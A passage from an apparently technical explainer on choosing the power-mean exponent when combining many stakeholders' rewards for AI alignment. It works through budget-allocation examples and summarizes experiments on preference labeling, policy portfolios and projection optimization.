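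Variance voting, like rescaling a person's rewards once across all prompts, measures a theory's stakes in one decision only against that theory's stakes in other decisions.

It also has a weakness that Nash voting avoided in the same test. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" option, scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Neither theory favors it, but it greatly increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores, so the difference between 1 death and X deaths counts for less after rescaling. In the simplified calculation, the agent now diverts the trolley only when X is above about 32. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on the same family of methods, notes that this problem is general. If a rescaling method never picks an option that everyone considers worse than another, and doesn't let one party dictate the result, then irrelevant options can change its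 choice and a party can gain by lying. If a dataset of ratings includes a few answers that one group finds appalling, that group could therefore have less influence over all the other answers.

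## Choosing the exponent when both problems are present

Capping or rescaling rewards changes how much each person counts, but the designer still has to choose the exponent p. The choice is hardest when one person in the group has a very high conversion rate and another has a very low one, because moving p to reduce one person's advantage increases the other's.

### A range for p in the budget model

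Suppose a designer divides a budget among ten people with linear returns. One person has a conversion rate of 10, eight have a rate of 1, and one has a rate of 0.1.

| Exponent p | Share at rate 10 | Share of each person at rate 1 | Share at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.8% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
| −0.18 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.13 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.5% | 0.6% |

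One way to limit both advantages is to require that nobody's share be more than K times anyone else's. Let R be the highest conversion rate divided by the lowest. By the share formula, the fastest converter's share is R^(p/(1−p)) times the slowest converter's, so this number must lie between 1/K and K. Taking logarithms gives

−ln K ≤ (p/(1−p)) × ln R ≤ ln K.

Multiplying by 1 − p, which is positive for p below 1, and solving each side for p gives

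−ln K/(ln R − ln K) ≤ p ≤ ln K/(ln R + ln K).

The lower limit exists only if K is smaller than R, because even maximin gives the slowest converter just R times the fastest converter's share.

With diminishing returns, where u_i = a_i·x_i^b, the same steps lead to

−ln K/(ln R − b·ln K) ≤ p ≤ ln K/(ln R + b·ln K).

| Ratio of rates R | Largest ratio of shares K | Range of p, linear returns | Range of p, b = 0.5 |
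|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.41 to 0.37 | −0.83 to 0.45 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.43 to 0.23 | −0.35 to 0.26 |
| 10 | 5 | −2.32 to 0.41 | −1.07 to 0.52 |
| 100 | 2 | −0.18 to 0.13 | −0.16 to 0.14 |

Diminishing returns raise both limits, because they weaken the fast converter's advantage and strengthen the slow converter's.

These ranges depend on the model's assumptions. They all include 0 because, in the model, anyone who receives nothing has a reward of 0. If everyone instead starts with a reward of 50, as in the earlier example where one person has a rate of 10 and nine have a rate of 1, p must lie between about −3.4 and −0.68 for K = 2, which rules out the geometric mean (p = 0).

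Limiting the gap in shares can still leave a large gap in rewards. With linear returns and no starting reward, the ratio of the fastest converter's reward to the slowest converter's is R times the ratio of their shares. If R is 10 and the slow converter gets twice the fast converter's share, the fast converter still has five times the reward. No exponent can keep both the slow converter's advantage in share and the fast converter's advantage in reward below the square root of R, which is 3.16 here. Both equal 3.16 at p = −1, which is well outside the range for K = 2. A designer therefore has to decide whether equal treatment means similar shares or similar rewards before using this calculation.

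### Stating the exponent as a rate of exchange

Most designers don't know their stakeholders' conversion rates, and few people have an opinion about whether p should be 0.2 or −0.4. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes the general criticism of α-fairness (the same family, with α = 1 − p), which is that it is often unclear in advance which value suits an application.

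The exponent p is easier to choose by asking how much one person may lose for another to gain, which is how *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* interprets it. For small changes, the most the better-off person may lose per unit the worse-off person gains is the ratio of their weights, (u_j/u_i)^(1−p), where u_j is the higher reward. When the rewards are 1 and 10, this rate is 1 at p = 1, 5.9 at p = 0.23, 10 at p = 0 and 27 at p = −0.43.

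A designer can also choose an acceptable rate of loss and derive the exponent from it. If they would accept a loss of up to 5 per unit gained when one person has 10 times the other's reward, the exponent is p = 1 − ln 5/ln 10 = 0.30. The same exponent implies a rate of 25 when one person has 100 times the other's reward. If that rate seems wrong to the designer, no single exponent represents their view.

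Another option is to replace the exponent with a threshold Δ, measured in units of reward. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes a family in which Δ = 0 gives the plain sum and infinite Δ gives maximin. In between, everyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they had that person's reward, and anyone further above counts for more. *Operational Research* (2023) suggests that Δ may have a practical meaning that α lacks. The rule's clear weakness is that it ignores gains within the threshold. If the lowest reward is 2 and Δ is 3, raising someone else from 2.5 to 4.5 doesn't change the score. A later version fixes this by using leximax instead of maximin, so that other badly off people count too.

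### Moving the exponent from 1 to −5

Ding and colleagues tested how much the exponent matters when developers divide scarce human labels among many people. In their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, an AI model predicts the preferences that humans don't label, and its predictions are less accurate for some people than for others.

The main experiment used four sets of simulated people, called personas, with 67 to 77 in each set. Each persona had a known preference in over 600 pairs of answers. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, estimated the probability of each preference, and the method could replace 20% of these estimates with the true preferences. A persona's utility was 1 minus the average squared error of the resulting labels, so it measured how accurately the labels represented that persona's preferences.

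The method repeatedly picks the comparison whose label is expected to raise the objective most. To a close approximation, a label's priority is the product of three numbers:

(expected error removed) × (persona's fixed weight) × (persona's utility + 0.5)^(p−1).

The true error is unknown before labeling, so three larger models estimate it. The fixed weight lets developers favor a target group, which was a random tenth of the personas in the main experiment.

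With equal weights and p = 1, the method raised average utility from about 82% to 90%, compared with 85% for choosing labels at random. The average for the worst-served tenth rose from 77–78% to 87–88%. Lowering p from 1 to −5 then added only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points for that group.

The formula predicts an effect this small. In the Africa collection, average utility before labeling was 0.819, and the worst-served tenth averaged 0.771. After adding 0.5, these become 1.319 and 1.271. At p = −5, someone at the lower level has (1.319/1.271)^6 ≈ 1.25 times the weight of someone at the average. In the other three collections, this ratio is between 1.18 and 1.22. The utilities were so similar that an exponent of −5 barely distinguished between people, even though it sounds close to maximin.

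The expected error varied much more than the weight did. If the small model gives a preference a probability of 90% and the larger models give it 10%, the expected squared error is 0.73. If all the models give it 60%, the error is 0.24. A 25% difference in weight can't reverse a threefold difference in expected error. The plain average also favored the worst-served personas, because their labels had more errors to correct. In the budget model's terms, the people with the lowest utility tended to have high conversion rates, so there was little conflict for the exponent to settle.

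Explicit weights had a far larger effect. Doubling the target group's weight at p = 1 raised its utility by 9.01 to 10.06 points. The group received over a third of the budget, enough to label more than 70% of its comparisons, while average utility and the worst-served tenth's utility both fell. Lowering p to −5 with the doubled weight mostly limited the target group's gain, reducing its utility by about five or six points, while the worst-served tenth regained 1.16 to 1.54 points. At p = −5, a target member whose labels are all correct has about 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary persona at 0.89, compared with twice the weight at p = 1.

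Ding and colleagues also prove that if only one allocation maximizes the minimum utility, a sufficiently negative exponent makes the fixed weights irrelevant. But with the Africa collection's weights, if the best possible minimum utility is 0.90 and the next best is 0.89, the proof guarantees that the weights are irrelevant only when p is below about −620, though a less negative exponent might also work.

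Giving extra weight to the people who start out worst off doesn't replace a lower exponent either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the tenth with the lowest estimated utility and set p = −5, that group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points over the plain average. But the tenth who ended up worst served lost 0.2 to 0.6 points, because different people were now at the bottom.

### When a low exponent makes a large difference

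The same researchers ran the method on real people's answers to multiple-choice opinion questions in four US regions, where utilities were much further apart. Before labeling, average utility was 42% to 44%, and utility for the worst-served tenth was 23% to 26%. At p = −5, someone at the lower level has about four times the weight of someone at the average.

For a version that could see every true answer while choosing, changing from p = 1 and equal weights to p = −5 and a doubled target weight raised the worst-served tenth from about 43% to 60%. The change in weights may account for part of this, but the target group was again random, so favoring it probably didn't help the worst-served people much. Average utility rose by exactly 20 points under both settings, the most that correcting 20% of the labels can achieve. There were more completely wrong guesses than the budget could correct,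 so a low exponent could direct the corrections to the worst-served people without reducing the average.

The practical method, which had to estimate the errors, improved results for the worst-served tenth by only 0.9 to 3.3 points after the same change. A low exponent can't direct labels to the worst-served people unless the developer can identify them.

The effects also nearly disappeared once the researchers trained models on the labels. In the two persona collections, four combinations of exponent and group weight gave results within 0.13 percentage points of one another. At p = 1, doubling the target group's weight lowered the trained model's accuracy for that group by about 0.1 points. Choosing the labels with this method instead of at random gained at least 0.37 points. For this task, choosing informative labels mattered more than choosing the exponent, and the objective's score on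 the training data was a poor guide to who would benefit from the model.

### A few policies that cover every exponent

A designer who can't justify one exponent can look at the policies that different exponents produce. Kim and colleagues build a portfolio, a small set of policies chosen so that for every exponent p from minus infinity to 1, at least one is nearly optimal.

The portfolio algorithm starts at p = −ln N/ln(1/c), where N is the number of stakeholders and c is the fraction of the best possible score that the portfolio must guarantee. With 12 stakeholders and c = 0.9, p is about −24. The best policy at that exponent also meets the 90% guarantee at every lower exponent, because a power mean with such a low p is within 10% of the minimum. The algorithm then finds a higher exponent up to which this policy still guarantees 90%, trains a new policy at that exponent, and repeats until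 it reaches p = 1.

The number of policies needed depends on c and on the ratio between the largest and smallest possible rewards, but not on the number of stakeholders. If that ratio is 10 and c = 0.9, the proven upper bound is about 45 policies. The experiments needed far fewer. Each score below is the fraction of the best possible score that a portfolio achieved at the exponent where it did worst.

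| Policies in the portfolio | Disaster relief | Optimizations run | Health calls | Optimizations run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.924 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.982 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 19 | 0.982 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.982 | 25 |

The disaster relief problem was a simulation in which an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighborhoods. The other problem used data from an Indian organization that chooses which mothers receive calls from health workers. In the health worker problem, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible score at every exponent, so members who disagreed about p would each lose at most 8% by their own standard if they adopted it. In the disaster relief problem, the loss could be as high as 29% with one policy but only 0.2% with four.

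A method that needs less computation starts with a very low exponent and p = 1, then repeatedly tries the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. It scored 0.921 in the disaster problem with two optimizations, and adding one to three more policies didn't raise the score. Optimizing two randomly chosen exponents scored 0.890, so careful selection mattered little for small portfolios. Results were less regular in a simulated taxi problem, where a portfolio of three policies scored 0.97, one of eight scored 0.87 and one of ten scored 0.99. The researchers attribute the drop to randomness in training.

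These scores measure how well a policy satisfies each version of the objective, so a high score doesn't mean that everyone is treated similarly. Rewards of 1 and 9 have the same power mean as rewards of 9 and 1. The best achievable score also changes smoothly with p even where the best policy changes abruptly. At such a point, two policies have the same score but may affect people very differently. This is a good reason to show decision-makers each person's or group's rewards under every policy in the portfolio, along with the scores.

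In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to fixed weights on several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They point out that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike the model that weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce, so it helps to inspect a few candidate models before choosing. But the guaranteed upper bound on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of rewards. Covering every exponent is much easier than covering every possible set of weights for many stakeholders.

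*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) mentions another approach, learning the combining rule from past decisions. This could reveal the exponent an organization has in effect been using, but it would also reproduce any unfairness in those decisions.

### Optimizing a nonlinear average

Developers may avoid exponents other than 1 because the plain or weighted average is much easier to optimize. If they have already trained a separate policy for each reward, they can combine those policies into the best policy for a weighted average without further training, a shortcut that fails for other exponents. They raise each policy's probability for an answer to the power of that reward's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1 across all answers.

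*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of weighted-average problems. The target set contains every combination of rewards whose power mean is at least a chosen value. In each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected rewards, finds the point in the target set nearest to them, and uses the direction to that point as the weights for the next round. Other things being equal, these weights depend on the rewards at that point in the same way as in the pull formula.

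They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with seven rounds and p = 0.5. The table shows the distance from the target set when two rewards had equal weights, so lower is better.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and humor |
|---|---|---|
| Projection optimization | 0.015 | 0.720 |
| Averaging the models' parameters | 0.078 | 0.882 |
| Multiplying the policies' probabilities | 0.103 | 0.723 |
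| Training directly on the power mean | 1.314 | 1.970 |

Projection optimization came closest to the target in nine of the ten combinations of weights and rewards tested. The test favors it, since neither of the two linear methods was designed to reach that target. Direct training failed badly, probably because the researchers had to replace negative rewards with 0, so an improvement from −2 to −1 gave the model no signal.

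The evidence is weaker at the maximin limit. Compared with max-min training, projection optimization had a higher minimum reward for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 versus −0.135) but a lower one for harmlessness and humor (1.097 versus 1.146). In another test, with two simulated groups that used different exponents, it came closer to satisfying both in seven of ten cases. The experiments show that nonlinear averages are practical to optimize, but not how well the method handles a utility monster or a hard-to-satisfy stakeholder, because the rewards in all these tests represent qualities of an answer rather than people.

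### Checking who decides the outcome

A designer can test a proposed exponent without knowing anyone's conversion rate, as long as they have estimates of each person's reward under the available policies. Suppose ten people face three policies.

| Option | Each of eight people | High-intensity person | Hard-to-satisfy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

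The designer can begin by computing each person's pull for a move away from option 1. At p = 1, everyone's weight is 0.1, so a move toward option 2 has a pull of +1 from the high-intensity person and −0.1 from each of the eight others affected. The total is +0.2, and all of the positive pull comes from one person. At p = 0, the high-intensity person's pull falls to +0.57 and the eight people's combined pull is −0.75. Pull only helps the designer see which people to look at, and comparing whole options still requires calculating the power means.

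Another test is to remove one person at a time and see whether the best option changes.

| Exponent p | Best option | Person whose removal changes it |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 | Hard-to-satisfy person |
| 0 | 1 | Nobody |
| 1 | 2 | High-intensity person |

The designer should worry if one person decides many outcomes against large majorities. Being decisive isn't wrong in itself, since removing any member of the majority in a five-to-four vote produces a tie. The test can miss a problem when several people want the same thing. If two people each gain 10 from a change and eight people each lose 1, removing either of the two at p = 1 doesn't change the outcome, but removing both does. The designer should also remove groups, especially accounts that may belong to the same person and annotators who gave nearly identical answers.

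Option 1 is best for p between about −3.5 and 0.77, option 2 for higher p, and option 3 for lower p. This range is much wider than the ones in the budget model because the designer has only three options and can't shift resources a little at a time. Someone choosing between p = 0 and p = 0.5 doesn't need to settle the matter here, since option 1 is best at both values.

The sweep should include different zero points. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, option 1 is best for exponents from about −17 to 0.52. This changes the choice from option 1 to option 2 at an exponent of 0.6, and from option 3 to option 1 at an exponent of −5.

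Finally, the designer should check who gains at each end of the sweep and why. If the person who gains near p = 1 merely uses a wide rating range, the designer should correct the ratings before considering a lower exponent. If that person has a serious illness and the answers concern its treatment, a lower exponent may suppress a good claim. The person who gains at very negative p may be badly served by every available answer, have expensive tastes, or simply give low ratings. The designer should repeat these checks with rewards measured on the trained model, since the differences that Ding and colleagues found in the training data had almost vanished after training.
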